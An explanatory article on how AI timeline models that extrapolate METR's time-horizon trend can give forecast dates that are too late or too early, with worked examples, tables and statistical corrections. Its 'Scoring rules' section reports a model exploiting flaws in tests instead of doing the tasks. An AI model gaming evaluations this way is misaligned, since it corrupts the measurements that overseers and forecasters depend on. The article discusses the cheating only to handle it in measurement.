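# Why AI timeline models built on past trends can forecast dates that are too late, and how to correct them

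## How a trend becomes a date, and what makes the date too late

An AI timeline model uses data on past AI progress to estimate a date, or a spread of dates, for a future capability. This capability, called the milestone, might be the full automation of coding or an AI that can replace a company's research staff. People who have to prepare for such a system, by writing laws or building safeguards, work backwards from the forecast date, so they will start too late if that date is too late.

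Surveys and prediction markets also produce dates, but they collect people's judgement and need no explicit calculation. Explicit models fall into three main families. Models of compute requirements estimate how much computing power it would take to train a capable enough system, then work out when a developer could afford that much. The best known is Ajeya Cotra's "biological anchors" report, which has a median of 2052 according to a review by Epoch AI, a research institute. Models of benchmark trends track how well successive AI systems do on a set of tasks and extend the trend. Models with research feedback also account for AI taking over part of AI research, which brings the next systems sooner.

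In every family of models, the modeller has to supply a measure, a trend, a threshold and a rule. The measure is a number that puts AI systems from different years on a single scale, and the trend is how that number changes over time. The threshold is the value that counts as reaching the milestone. The rule determines whether the trend continues unchanged, slows down when money or chips run short, or speeds up once AI does some of the research. A modeller who just extends the line on a chart has adopted the first of these rules, perhaps without noticing.

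### The time horizon

Much of the recent work on benchmark trends relies on the 50% time horizon, a measure from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. A system's 50% time horizon is the length of task, measured in skilled-human working time, that it completes half the time. In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) put together 170 tasks, mostly in software and machine learning. One of the easiest was picking out a shell script from four file names, which takes a person about three seconds. One of the harder ones was writing custom graphics-processor code for a trading tool, which takes eight hours. The researchers timed skilled professionals on most of the tasks and used the geometric mean of the successful attempts as each task's length. They estimated the length of tasks that had no human times.

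They then ran each AI system about eight times on every task and fitted a curve to its successes and failures:

$$p = \sigma\big(\beta(\log h - \log t)\big), \qquad \sigma(x) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-x}}$$

Here *p* is the chance that the system succeeds at a task that takes a human time *t*. The system's 50% horizon, *h*, is the value of *t* at which *p* equals one half, and *β* sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. Horizons for other success rates can be calculated from *h* and *β*. The 80% horizon is *h* × (1/4)^(1/*β*), and in the 2025 data it was four to six times shorter than the 50% horizon.

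The horizon expresses difficulty as the hours a human would need for a task, not the hours an AI can work unattended. AI agents typically finish the tasks they can do several times faster than people, according to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, a page of running results. The human used for comparison is someone like a new hire or a freelancer, who lacks the background knowledge of an experienced team member.

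Kwa and colleagues plotted the logarithm of the horizon against release date for models from 2019 to early 2025, and the points lay close to a straight line. The horizon therefore doubled at a roughly steady rate, once every 207 days (95% interval 166 to 240 days). METR (2026) later enlarged the suite to 228 tasks and got a long-run doubling time of 196 days, but fits to recent models alone give much shorter times, as low as 89 days.

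### From the line to April 2030

Reading a date off such a line takes one formula:

$$\text{time remaining} = \text{doubling time} \times \log_2\!\left(\frac{\text{threshold}}{\text{present value}}\right)$$

The logarithm counts the doublings still to come, and the doubling time turns that count into days.

The present value comes from Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in February 2026. In a post on how modelling assumptions affect its results, METR (2026) puts the model's 50% horizon at 11 hours 59 minutes, or about 12 hours. This is already close to 16 hours, above which METR warns that values are unreliable with its current tasks. If the threshold is 2,000 hours, or one working year, the horizon must grow by a factor of about 167, which is 7.4 doublings. At 207 days each, these take about 4.2 years, so the trend line crosses the threshold in April 2030.

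The 2,000-hour threshold is only an illustration, though it has some precedent. *The Customer Is the Builder* (2026), a paper on coding agents and the economics of software, extends METR's trend to a working day, week, month and year, and also counts the year as 2,000 hours. It treats the resulting dates as extrapolations rather than forecasts of product replacement. Kwa and colleagues preferred a threshold of one working month, or 167 hours, partly because new employees start to be useful at around that point. With that threshold and the other numbers unchanged, the trend would reach it in spring 2028.

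The date also applies only to the kind of task METR uses, which is self-contained and automatically scored. On METR's 16-point messiness scale, none of the longer tasks in the original suite scored above 8, while writing a good research paper would score at least 9. *Finally, A Way to Measure AI Progress; Everyone's Misreading It* gives this gap as one of several reasons why the trend alone does not provide a date for AI that could replace most workers. A modeller who wants such a date has to argue for the step from the trend to that date.

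Some mistakes in the formula cost much more than others, as a few variations on the baseline show.

| Change to the baseline | Crossing date |
|---|---|
| None | April 2030 |
| Present value doubled, or threshold halved | September 2029 |
| Present value halved, or threshold doubled | November 2030 |
| Doubling time of 166 days | June 2029 |
| Doubling time of 240 days | December 2030 |
| Pace doubles after four more doublings | April 2029 |
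| Pace halves after four more doublings | March 2032 |

The present value and the threshold are inside the logarithm, so a factor of two in either moves the date by one doubling time, and even a factor of ten moves it by less than two years. For example, METR found that Claude Opus 4.6's horizon drops to 7 hours 11 minutes without the publicly available tasks. This 40% cut delays the crossing by only five months. The doubling time is outside the logarithm, so the wait is proportional to it. Fortunately, the slope is the better-known quantity. As Kwa and colleagues explain, an easy or hard draw of tasks raises or lowers all models' horizons together and leaves the slope roughly unchanged.

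The last two rows concern the rule for what happens along the way, and use invented numbers to illustrate its effect. If AI help doubles the pace after four more doublings, the date is nearly a year earlier. If a chip shortage halves the pace at the same point, the date is nearly two years later. A slowdown by a given factor adds more time than a speed-up by the same factor saves, so a more detailed rule will not always shorten a forecast. Kwa and colleagues thought that training for agentic work and automating AI research would probably speed up the trend, and that limits on the growth of computing power could slow it.

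The formula also assumes that every doubling is equally hard. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) drops this assumption and refits METR's data with a flexible curve. In that fit, tasks hardly get harder for AI as the time they take humans rises from about 2 to 30 minutes. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. GPT-4 had a horizon of about 3.5 minutes and Claude 3.7 Sonnet had one of about an hour, so the trend since 2023 includes this easier range. If doublings were easier there, a line fitted through them may overstate the pace of later progress and give a date that is too early.

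### Late bias

A late bias is a feature of a model that makes its forecast date later than the evidence available at the time warrants. An early bias makes the date earlier than that evidence warrants. The outcome alone can't show whether a forecast was biased, because chance can make a sound forecast miss or a biased one come true.

Any of the baseline's four parts could make its date too late. The best systems may be more capable than the 12-hour figure suggests. The doubling time of 207 days may be too long, or the milestone may require less than 2,000 hours. Assuming a constant pace also leaves out any speed-up for which there is already evidence. Each of these claims needs evidence, and the opposite error in any part would make the date too early.

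Errors in METR's task timings can make forecast dates too late or too early. Kwa and colleagues counted only successful human attempts. They acknowledge that this makes the recorded task lengths too short, especially for long tasks, where people often fail. AI horizons therefore come out too low, which makes forecast dates too late. METR's later post describes an opposite effect. Estimates of task length are noisy, and the longest ones are likely to be exaggerated, which inflates the horizons of the strongest systems. One rough correction lowers those horizons by about 30%, although METR cannot rule out anything from 0 to 60%. In the baseline, a 30% reduction moves the forecast date three and a half months later.

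Uncertainty in the measured horizons can widen the range of forecast dates without biasing the middle date. METR (2026), in a note on the limits of the measure, gives Claude Opus 4.5 a horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes, with an interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to over 20 hours, and says that error bars have historically been about a factor of two each way. The enlarged suite has 31 tasks that take eight hours or more, and METR had timed people on only five of them. A factor of two each way spreads the baseline crossing from September 2029 to November 2030 but leaves the middle at April 2030. The spread does change the chance of an early arrival, which the middle date alone doesn't show.

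Two modellers can choose different values for something the data do not settle without either being biased. *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories*, a statistical reanalysis of the same results, compares four growth curves that fit equally well so far but give different forecasts. The 95% range for reaching a horizon of 125 years is June 2031 to October 2033 on the steady trend, and July 2028 to March 2032 on a trend that bends upwards. A modeller can defensibly prefer the steady trend if they explain why, but reporting its range as the whole uncertainty biases the forecast late, because the evidence does not exclude the earlier dates.

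### Two meanings of "conservative"

Some forecasters deliberately choose assumptions that make their dates later, and say so. In METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026), Thomas Kwa built a model with research feedback on what he calls deliberately conservative assumptions. He ruled out superexponential growth of the time horizon, in which each doubling takes less time than the one before. He also assumed that AI approaches full automation of AI research but never reaches it, and that automated work cannot replace the work that remains with humans. Under that last assumption, automating a fraction *f* of the tasks speeds up research labour by at most 1/(1 − *f*), or tenfold when AI does 90% of them. Kwa also names a choice that makes the date earlier, a formula in which extra computing power makes up for scarce labour rather freely. Because he states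 these assumptions, readers can tell that they aren't all best guesses, and can change any they disagree with and run the model again.

"Conservative" here means cautious about a claim. Kwa wants to show that existing trends lead to extremely powerful AI even without the most dramatic feedback effects, so he grants the sceptic assumptions that slow progress. This is good practice in an argument and strengthens his case, because a conclusion that survives those assumptions should hold without them too.

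Those assumptions are incautious for someone who must have safeguards ready in time, because each one moves the date later and so seems to permit a later start. Suppose a regulator needs eighteen months to set up inspections, expects AI to cross the threshold in April 2030, and so begins in October 2028. If the doubling time is 166 days, AI crosses the threshold in June 2029 and the inspectors are ten months late. If it is 240 days, they are ready eight months early and have little to do until then. Which error is worse depends on what the inspections are meant to prevent, but few people would consider the two equally bad.

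*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a RAND report by Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), warns planners against anchoring on comfortable futures that seem probable, and adds that plans for harder cases often serve well in easier ones. This supports caution in planning, but it does not justify a model whose dates are too early. If the modeller shifts every parameter towards an early date to be safe and the planner then adds a safety margin, caution is counted twice and nobody can tell how large the total margin is. It is better to keep the model's median date as accurate as the evidence allows and to apply caution in a separate decision, such as being ready by the date when there is a one-in-ten chance that AGI has already arrived.

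## Choosing the data: measurements that lag behind or reach their ceiling

The baseline treats Claude Opus 4.6's 12-hour horizon as the best AI could do in February 2026 and takes its doubling time from a line through earlier models' horizons. If the measurements fall short of what the strongest systems could do, the forecast comes out late. How late depends mostly on whether the shortfall stays the same or grows over the years.

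A constant shortfall in the measurements has little effect on the forecast date because it leaves the slope of the trend unchanged. In foxphilip's example from *The METR Chart and Exponential AI Progress*, a true horizon of 16 hours instead of 12 would bring the baseline crossing only three months closer.

A growing shortfall also makes measured progress look too slow. Suppose that tests recorded 90% of the best model's true horizon in early 2023 and only 50% in early 2026. The true horizon today is then 24 hours, and its doubling time over those three years was about 178 days, not the measured 207. With both corrections, the trend crosses the 2,000-hour threshold in March 2029. Doubling the present value but keeping the measured doubling time would put the crossing in September 2029.

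### Unreleased models

A company has a model for some time before releasing it, so a chart of release dates places every model too late. If the delay is always three months, dating models by when they first existed moves every point three months earlier and doesn't change the slope. The baseline's 2,000-hour system would then exist inside a company in January 2030 and be released to the public in April.

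The choice between these dates depends on the milestone. AI that speeds up AI research will do this inside the company before it is released, so a takeoff forecast should use the internal date. A forecast of when customers can buy a system needs no correction for the release delay, because the data and the milestone both include it.

If the delay between finishing and releasing a model grows over time, it also changes the slope of the trend. For example, if the delay grows by one month a year, models finished 12 months apart are released 13 months apart, so the doubling time measured from release dates is 13/12 of the true one. Correcting for this would shorten the baseline's doubling time from 207 days to 191 and bring the crossing about four months closer, in addition to the shift from the delay itself.

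Anthropic's models give some idea of the size of the effect. The company tracks them on its own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines many benchmarks into one score per model. In the system card for Claude Haiku 5.5, a small model launched in October 2026, Anthropic reported that its progress had sped up by a factor of about 1.7. A month later, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) put the factor at 1.9. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR said its figure was higher because it included models Anthropic had not yet released.

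The difference between 1.7 and 1.9 is small compared with METR's 95% interval, which runs from 1.5 to 2.8. It also has little effect on the forecast date. If the baseline's time horizon sped up by the same factor as the index, which nobody has established, using 1.9 instead of 1.7 would move the forecast crossing three months earlier.

Unreleased models may matter more for deciding what kind of change took place. In his newsletter, thezvi, Zvi Mowshowitz concedes that with public models alone, one could still argue for a single jump with Claude Mythos and an otherwise unchanged pace, but he thinks the internal models rule this out. In *dprkay's Shortform* (2026), the forum user dprkay redraws METR's chart in several ways and agrees that a jump alone does not fit, but finds that a jump followed by a slope 1.63 times the old one fits quite well.

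*nostalgebraist's Shortform* (begun in 2024) points out that the break in Anthropic's trend in late 2025 is visible in the ordinary ECI, even without internal models. A modeller who watched only released systems would have seen the acceleration but perhaps underestimated it.

A model can go unreleased for months and still be only slightly more capable than public models. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* lists three unreleased systems, codenamed Model 2, Model 3 and Model 4, whose training ended in July, August–September and September–October 2026. Model 2 had gone unreleased for at least three months when METR published its assessment on 5 November. But dprkay notes that on METR's chart, Model 2 and an early version of Model 3 score 1.6 to 1.7 points above the public models with the same dates. At the recent pace of 29 points a year, that is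 about three weeks of progress.

To correct for this, forecasters can date models by when their training ended, or by first internal use if the company discloses it, and otherwise try a range of delays between that date and release. They have to apply the same rule to the whole series. Adding unreleased models only at the recent end, because few older ones are known, raises the end of the trend line and can make progress appear to accelerate when it didn't. METR's data include one unreleased model from 2022, which does little to prevent this.

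Company documents can also lag behind actual progress. METR compared the risk report that Anthropic published in August 2026 with a private version and other internal data. According to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*, METR concluded that the public report "overall understates the level of acceleration".

### Tests that run out of hard tasks

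A test can't show which of two models is more capable if both solve nearly all of its tasks. METR estimated a 50% horizon of "at least 16 hours" for an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced in April 2026, with a 95% interval from 8.5 to 55 hours. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* attributes the width of that interval to the test suite, where only 5 of 228 tasks take people 16 hours or more. If the horizon was exactly 16 hours in April 2026 and grows at the baseline's pace, the forecast crossing is in March 2030. Starting from 8.5 hours instead moves it to September 2030, and starting from 55 hours moves it to March 2029.

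Other measures are reaching the same limit. According to Benzinga (2026), Anthropic's August risk report describes the company's most concrete task-based evaluations as beginning to "saturate", so that they no longer register gains. Switching to a harder benchmark isn't enough to continue the trend. *Finally, A Way to Measure AI Progress; Everyone's Misreading It* explains that scores on the new test are not comparable with those on the old one, so the trend line has to start again.

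An invented data set can show how a ceiling affects a fitted line. Suppose two companies each release a model every six months. The stronger models have horizons of 2, 4, 8, 16, 32 and 64 hours, and the weaker ones have horizons of 0.5, 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16 hours, so the true doubling time is six months. The test suite cannot measure horizons above 16 hours, and the last two of the stronger models are above this ceiling. The modeller can handle those two models in several ways before fitting a straight line to the logarithms of the horizons.

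| Treatment of the two models at the ceiling | Fitted doubling time | Line reaches 2,000 hours |
|---|---|---|
| True values (unknown to the modeller) | 6.0 months | Month 66 |
| Recorded as 16 hours | 7.4 months | Month 79 |
| Dropped | 7.4 months | Month 80 |
| Entered as "more than 16 hours" | 6.5 months | Month 71 |

Recording the two models as 16 hours flattens the trend line because it treats progress as having stopped. Dropping them flattens the line just as much, even though it seems more careful, because it removes only recent models, and removes them for being strong, while weaker models from the same period stay in the data and pull the line down.

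The last row uses a standard method for lower bounds, known as censored regression. Write *y* for the logarithm of a horizon and *x* for the date, and suppose that models scatter around the line *a* + *bx* with standard deviation *σ*. The method chooses the line that maximises

$$\prod_{\text{measured}} \frac{1}{\sigma}\,\phi\!\left(\frac{y_i-a-bx_i}{\sigma}\right)\;\times\;\prod_{\text{at ceiling}} \Phi\!\left(\frac{a+bx_j-c}{\sigma}\right)$$

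where *c* is the logarithm of the ceiling, *φ* is the normal density and *Φ* its cumulative distribution. A measured model pulls the line towards its own value. A model at the ceiling contributes only the probability that its true value lies above *c*, so it penalises a line that passes well below the ceiling and hardly affects one that passes well above it. In the example this removes nine of the fourteen months of error that dropping the models caused. The rest remains because the data do not show how far above 16 hours those two models really are.

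For the same reason, lower bounds cannot reveal an acceleration that happens entirely above the ceiling, though they keep the ceiling from being mistaken for a slowdown.

The lower bound for Claude Mythos Preview is less certain than in the invented cases, since its interval extends down to 8.5 hours. A modeller should not treat 16 hours as a hard floor, but should enter the interval or, preferably, fit the trend to the individual successes and failures on each task. The ceiling does not affect the baseline's 207 days, because the data behind that figure end in early 2025, far below the ceiling. The error would arise when someone updates the trend line with models from 2026.

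Adding longer tasks is the real fix, but it is expensive. In January 2026, METR added some and removed flawed tasks, and its estimate of the pace of progress rose, according to the forum post *metr time horizons now 10x year*. Raising the ceiling would have that effect, but removing flawed tasks and the newer models may explain part of the increase.

An easier option is to use a stricter success rate, which yields shorter horizons that the task suite can still measure. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours* gives that model's horizon as 4 hours 49 minutes at a 50% success rate and 27 minutes at 80%. Older models had also managed about 27 minutes at 80%, so at that time the chart showed a record at the 50% rate but almost no progress at the 80% rate. If a forecast switches to a stricter success rate, the horizon it uses as its threshold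 has to change too.

### Small budgets

An evaluator also decides how many tokens (the chunks of text a model reads and writes) a model may use on a task, and which tools it gets. If the token budget is too small, the score reflects the budget as well as the model. When METR evaluated GPT-5 in August 2025, it ran extra tests to check whether the model needed more tokens.

Princeton's HAL leaderboard lists two runs with the same agent software on ScienceAgentBench, a set of 102 scientific programming tasks. *Claude Haiku 4.5 (October 2025)* scored 18.63% for a total of $2.66, and *Claude Haiku 4.5 High (October 2025)* scored 23.53% for $3.41. The second run cost 28% more and solved five more tasks, a difference that could be luck. The low cost of both runs stands out more, at about three cents a task, which is a tiny fraction of what a company would pay a person to do the same work.

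Companies can spend far more than that on their own problems. thezvi quotes the forecaster Peter Wildeford, who estimates that AI companies use something like 10,000 times as much computing power to run their models as outsiders do. He offers the number loosely, and it is too rough to use in a timeline model, but it suggests that a benchmark run may be a poor guide to what a company gets from the same system.

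Small token budgets distort the measured trend if the gap between what models score and what they could score with more tokens changes over time. If newer models make better use of extra tokens but evaluators keep the old limits, the tests understate each new model by more than the one before, and the trend line is too flat. If evaluators instead raise their budgets each year without saying so, the line can be too steep, because part of the growth comes from spending, which cannot rise at that pace indefinitely.

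The solution is to report each model's score at several budgets and fit a separate trend at each. A forecaster can then use the budget a company would plausibly pay at the milestone. Anthropic took a step towards this with Haiku 5.5, which lets users adjust the model's effort. It published results on three benchmarks at different effort settings, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic unveils Haiku 5.5, its third AI model in a month*.

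Evaluators also need to state whether a test's budget is in dollars or tokens. Haiku 5.5 costs a tenth as much per token as Haiku 4.5, while Anthropic says the cost of running it fell by around 75%. A fixed dollar limit therefore gives the new model ten times as many tokens as the old one, an advantage it doesn't have when the limit is in tokens.

### Scoring rules

Models sometimes pass a task by exploiting a flaw in the test instead of doing the work. Metavert reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol did this often enough that METR said in June 2026 it could not produce a robust time horizon for the model. METR's values were 11.3 hours, 71 hours and more than 270 hours, depending on how it counted the cheating.

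This range is much wider than any other in this section. At the baseline's pace, a starting value of 11.3 hours in June 2026 gives a crossing in September 2030, 71 hours gives March 2029, and 270 hours gives February 2028.

Counting every cheating attempt as a failure gives the lowest horizon, and counting every one as a success gives the highest. These two estimates bound the model's ability, because we can't tell from a cheating attempt whether the model could have done the task honestly. Leaving the attempts out biases the estimate upward if models cheat mainly on tasks they can't otherwise do, because the remaining attempts on hard tasks are the ones that went well.

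A forecaster who has to use such a model should use its whole range of estimates to produce a range of forecast dates. Closing the loophole and running the tasks again would narrow that range. The most misleading choice is to change how cheating is scored partway through the series. If older models got credit for undetected cheating and newer ones get none, the trend seems to slow when the only change is better detection.

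### Errors that make models look stronger

Many errors make forecasts too early instead of too late. One is contamination, which occurs when a benchmark's problems or answers are in a model's training data, so the model can recall what it should have worked out. If newer models have seen more of the test than older ones, the trend line is too steep and the forecast is too early. Claude Opus 4.6's horizon drops when the public tasks are excluded, which is consistent with some contamination, although those tasks may just have been easier for it.

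Flawed tasks can bias results in either direction. A scorer that accepts wrong answers inflates the results, while one that rejects correct answers creates a false ceiling at which even a perfect model would seem to stop improving.

If the scores at the start of a series are too low, the climb since then looks steeper than it was, which biases forecasts toward dates that are too early. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR found an acceleration of 1.4, rather than 1.9, when it included models from all developers. One of METR's explanations is that Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low. Chan and Huamani mention the same possibility in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, and add that the gains may be limited to well-specified tasks.

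Chance can also distort the recent end of a trend. METR's 12-hour estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 was twice its estimate for GPT-5.2, released only two months earlier. Understanding AI attributes much of the recent impression that AI progress is accelerating to that result. A doubling time calculated from those two points alone would be two months, but it would rest on the part of the scale where METR has the fewest tasks.

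METR also corrected its own calculations in March 2026, which cut the horizons of recent models by up to 20%. Lowering the present value by 20% delays the baseline crossing by about two months. The correction also lowers the slope, because it affected recent models most. On a line drawn from GPT-4 to Claude Opus 4.6, a 20% cut at the recent end lengthens the doubling time by about 4%.

The baseline's 12 hours already includes the fix. A modeller who updates the series should replace all the old values, not just append new ones. Otherwise the values from before the fix stay too high while the later ones are correct, and the fitted line shows a slowdown that never happened.

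## Choosing the trend: how far back to look and which curve to fit

Two modellers who start from the same 12-hour horizon and use the same 2,000-hour threshold can get dates more than two years apart if they fit the trend to different years. The baseline's doubling time of 207 days comes from models released between 2019 and early 2025. When METR enlarged its task suite, it calculated doubling times for shorter periods and got 131 days for models released since 2023 and 89 days for those released since 2024. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) reviewed the new data for the AI Futures Model, a detailed timeline model with research feedback. In it, Daniel Kokotajlo put the current doubling time at 4 months and Eli Lifland put it at 4.5.

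| Basis of the trend | Doubling time | Baseline crosses 2,000 hours |
|---|---|---|
| Models from 2019 to early 2025 | 207 days | April 2030 |
| Models since 2023 | 131 days | September 2028 |
| Kokotajlo's 2026 estimate | 122 days | July 2028 |
| Models since 2024 | 89 days | November 2027 |

Kokotajlo and Lifland had both previously used a doubling time of 5.5 months. They shortened it because METR's new suite showed a faster trend, because newly tested models stayed on the fast trend that began in 2024, and because they had looked more closely at the older data points. In the baseline, shortening the doubling time from 5.5 months to 4 moves the crossing from June 2029 to July 2028. Their own forecasts are for the automated coder, an AI so useful that a company would rather lose its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. Kokotajlo's median moved from late 2029 to mid-2028,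 and Lifland's from early 2032 to mid-2030. The doubling time explains only part of those shifts, since Kokotajlo also lowered his threshold.

In March 2025 the choice of period hardly seemed to matter. An early version of Kwa's paper, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), reported that growth in 2023–2025 was within 11% of the 2019–2025 rate when the shortest tasks were excluded. There were already hints of faster growth. METR's post introducing the paper, also titled *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), got an earlier date from a line through 2024 and 2025 alone, and reported a doubling time of under three months on a separate set of real programming tasks. Still, a modeller had a decent reason to use the longer trend that spring, though that reason no longer held by early 2026.

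Part of the later change comes from the tasks rather than the models. On the old suite, the doubling time since 2023 was 165 days. On the new one, METR's estimates for two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57% while its estimate for GPT-5 rose by 55%, which shortened the doubling time to 131 days. In the baseline, that moves the forecast date eight months earlier. METR thinks the new suite is better overall but that its new tasks probably come from a slightly different distribution of difficulty, so neither slope is clearly the right one.

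The easy stretch between 2 and 30 minutes of human time probably explains little of why the line steepens after 2023, when models passed through that stretch. Nguyen and Fithian also estimated each model's ability directly, without converting it into human time. After rescaling, these estimates were almost identical to METR's published horizons.

### Long windows and short ones

A straight line fitted across a change of pace gives a slope between the old pace and the new one, often much closer to the old. Suppose the horizon doubles every seven months for five years and then every four months for two years, with models spread evenly throughout. An ordinary least-squares line through all seven years gives a doubling time of 6.1 months, less than a third of the way from seven months to four. At that rate, the baseline's 7.4 doublings take 45 months, instead of the 29.5 they would take at four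 months each.

The same line also ends too low. In this example it is below the newest model's horizon by a factor of 2.5, so a modeller who reads the present value off the line forecasts a date another eight months too late. The baseline avoids this second error because it starts from Claude Opus 4.6's measured horizon. If the pace had slowed instead, both errors would make the date too early.

Shortening the window removes this bias but makes the slope noisier. If models scatter around the line with standard deviation *σ*, and *n* of them lie evenly across a window of length *L*, then

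$$\text{standard error of the slope} \approx \frac{\sqrt{12}\,\sigma}{L\sqrt{n}}$$

Halving the window usually halves the number of models too, so the error in the estimated growth rate grows by a factor of about 2.8. With four record-setting models a year, a scatter of half a doubling and a true doubling time of four months, a two-year window will usually give an estimate between 3.3 and 5 months, but a one-year window can give anything from 2.5 to nearly 10 months.

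Real measurements can be even less precise. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) gives a horizon of three hours for GPT-5 in August 2025 and twelve hours for Claude Opus 4.6 six months later, which implies a doubling time of three months. But METR's interval for Claude Opus 4.6 runs from 5 to 66 hours. The doubling time would be eight months using the lower figure and about six weeks using the upper one. According to Lee, METR's own staff warned readers on Twitter not to rely too heavily on the latest results.

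Starting the window where the points on the chart begin to climb faster makes the slope too steep on average, because some of that climb will be luck. It is safer to pick a start date for a reason other than the slope, such as a known change in how companies train models. METR's since-2023 figure has an interval of 107 to 161 days, which puts the baseline crossing between April 2028 and May 2029. METR gives no interval for the 89-day figure.

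### Letting the curves compete

A modeller can test which curve would have forecast best instead of picking a window by eye. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) does this for four measures of progress: the ECI, the logarithm of METR's 50% horizon, a measure Epoch built from several mathematics benchmarks, and one it built from WeirdML V2, a test in which models get five attempts to submit working code and have no outside tools.

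For each measure, Epoch fitted eight curves, in which *y* is the score and *t* the time in years:

| Curve | Formula |
|---|---|
| One straight line | *y* = *a* + *bt* |
| Reasoning split | separate lines for reasoning and non-reasoning models |
| Piecewise line | one line, or two with a break placed by the data |
| Log-augmented line | *y* = *a* + *t*(*b* + *c* ln *t*) |
| Quadratic | *y* = *a* + *bt* + *ct*² |
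| Power law | *y* = *a* + *b*(*t* + *t*₀)^*p*, with *p* > 1 |
| Exponential | *y* = *a* + *b*e^(*ct*) |
| Hyperbolic | *y* = *a* + *b*/(*t*₀ − *t*), infinite at *t*₀ |

For METR's data, *y* is the logarithm of the horizon, so a straight line means that the horizon grows exponentially. Every curve below the straight line in the table allows faster than exponential growth.

Epoch then tested how well each curve would have forecast later data. It fitted the curve to data up to a cutoff (initially January 2024 for METR's horizons and June 2024 for the ECI), measured its error on later data, then added one more observation and repeated the process. Its main score was the error in the six months after the cutoff, a period it had chosen in advance. To test whether the result depended on a few models, it dropped observations and checked whether the ranking changed. It also prepared the data in four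 ways, for instance by counting only record-setting models or only the main releases from three companies, and reached the same broad conclusions each time.

Three of the four measures showed strong evidence that progress had accelerated rather than followed a single straight line from 2023 onward. Across those three, fitting separate lines to reasoning and non-reasoning models worked best. Reasoning models, which developers train to work through a problem before answering, started with a one-off jump and then improved two to three times as fast as non-reasoning models. The fourth measure, WeirdML, showed no acceleration, and a single straight line fitted it best. Epoch suggests the reason is that recent training has not focused on working with so few attempts and no tools, but it also had only about a year of WeirdML data from before reasoning models, which is too little to detect a change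 in the trend reliably.

This is good evidence against the 207-day line as a description of the present, but weaker evidence for any particular replacement, because several upward-bending curves did nearly as well on each measure. Epoch chose to divide the models by type after seeing what reasoning models could do, which a forecaster in early 2024 could not have done. It also allowed the smooth curves to bend only upwards, so the study tests for a speed-up much better than for a plateau. The three measures that sped up consist largely of programming and mathematics, where a computer can check the answer, so progress on other kinds of work may not have sped up as much.

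METR's since-2024 window includes the arrival of reasoning models in September 2024, and a line fitted across that one-off jump treats part of it as slope. If a two-year window has a jump of one doubling in the middle, the fit gives a doubling time of 3.2 months when the true one is four. That error would put the baseline crossing six months too early. A modeller who believes in the jump should fit the line to reasoning models only.

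### When each doubling is quicker than the last

In the simplest form of superexponential growth, every doubling takes a fixed fraction *r* of the time of the previous one. If the first takes *T*₀, then *n* doublings take

$$t_n = T_0\left(1 + r + r^2 + \dots + r^{\,n-1}\right) = T_0\,\frac{1-r^{\,n}}{1-r}$$

With *T*₀ at four months and each doubling 10% shorter, *r* is 0.9. The baseline's 7.4 doublings then take 21.6 months instead of 29.5. As *n* grows without limit, *r*ⁿ shrinks to nothing and the total approaches 4/0.1, or 40 months. Infinitely many doublings fit into that time, as the horizon itself shows when written as a function of the months *t* since February 2026:

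$$H(t) = 12\text{ hours} \times \left(1 - \frac{t}{40}\right)^{-6.58}$$

At 40 months, in June 2029, the bracket reaches zero and the horizon becomes infinite. The exponent is ln 2 / ln 0.9.

The date depends on when the shortening begins and on whether doublings get easier at all.

| Assumption | Months to 2,000 hours | Crossing |
|---|---|---|
| Every doubling takes 4 months | 29.5 | July 2028 |
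| Each takes 10% less, starting now | 21.6 | November 2027 |
| Each takes 10% less once the horizon passes 40 hours | 24.9 | March 2028 |
| Each takes 10% less once it passes 167 hours | 27.8 | May 2028 |
| Each takes 10% more, starting now | 40.8 | June 2029 |

If each doubling of the time horizon takes 10% longer than the one before, the horizon reaches one working year (2,000 hours) 19 months later than if each takes 10% less time. The gap grows to 44 months at a threshold of 20,000 hours. In the month when the slower forecast reaches 2,000 hours, the horizon in the faster one becomes infinite.

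### Whether horizons should behave this way

One argument for superexponential growth relies on the horizon being measured against humans. An AI that did better than humans on tasks of every length would have an infinite horizon, because there would be no length at which it began to fail half the time. An exponential is finite at every date, so if such an AI ever arrives, the horizon must grow faster than exponentially at some point before then.

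Todd's *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* summarises another argument, that an AI that has learned the planning and error correction needed for tasks of several weeks should also be able to manage tasks of several months. Doubling task length from one month to two mostly takes more of the same planning, whereas doubling it from one minute to two may take new specialist knowledge.

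The AI 2027 scenario, which Kokotajlo, Lifland and others published in 2025, gave superexponential growth a large share of its probability. In that model, the 80% horizon started at 15 minutes, the first doubling took 4.5 months and each later doubling took 10% less time than the one before. In *A deep critique of AI 2027's bad timeline models*, a computational physicist who writes as titotal worked out the curve and objected to nearly every part of it. The horizon, titotal pointed out, becomes infinite after 45 months (*T*₀/0.1, where *T*₀ is the first doubling time), whatever its starting value. Even if the horizon started at a nanosecond and the threshold were a trillion years, the superhuman coder would still arrive before the end of 2029. The 10% also had no stated uncertainty, although few numbers in the model mattered more.

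titotal also doubted that long tasks get easier in this way. An amateur can do a week's programming job by following tutorials, whereas a year's job calls for somebody with years of experience, and models have far more examples of short jobs to learn from. A commenter on Todd's post made a similar point about people. Junior developers who handle multiweek tasks well don't thereby become as good as senior ones at planning and guiding a project of a million lines of code.

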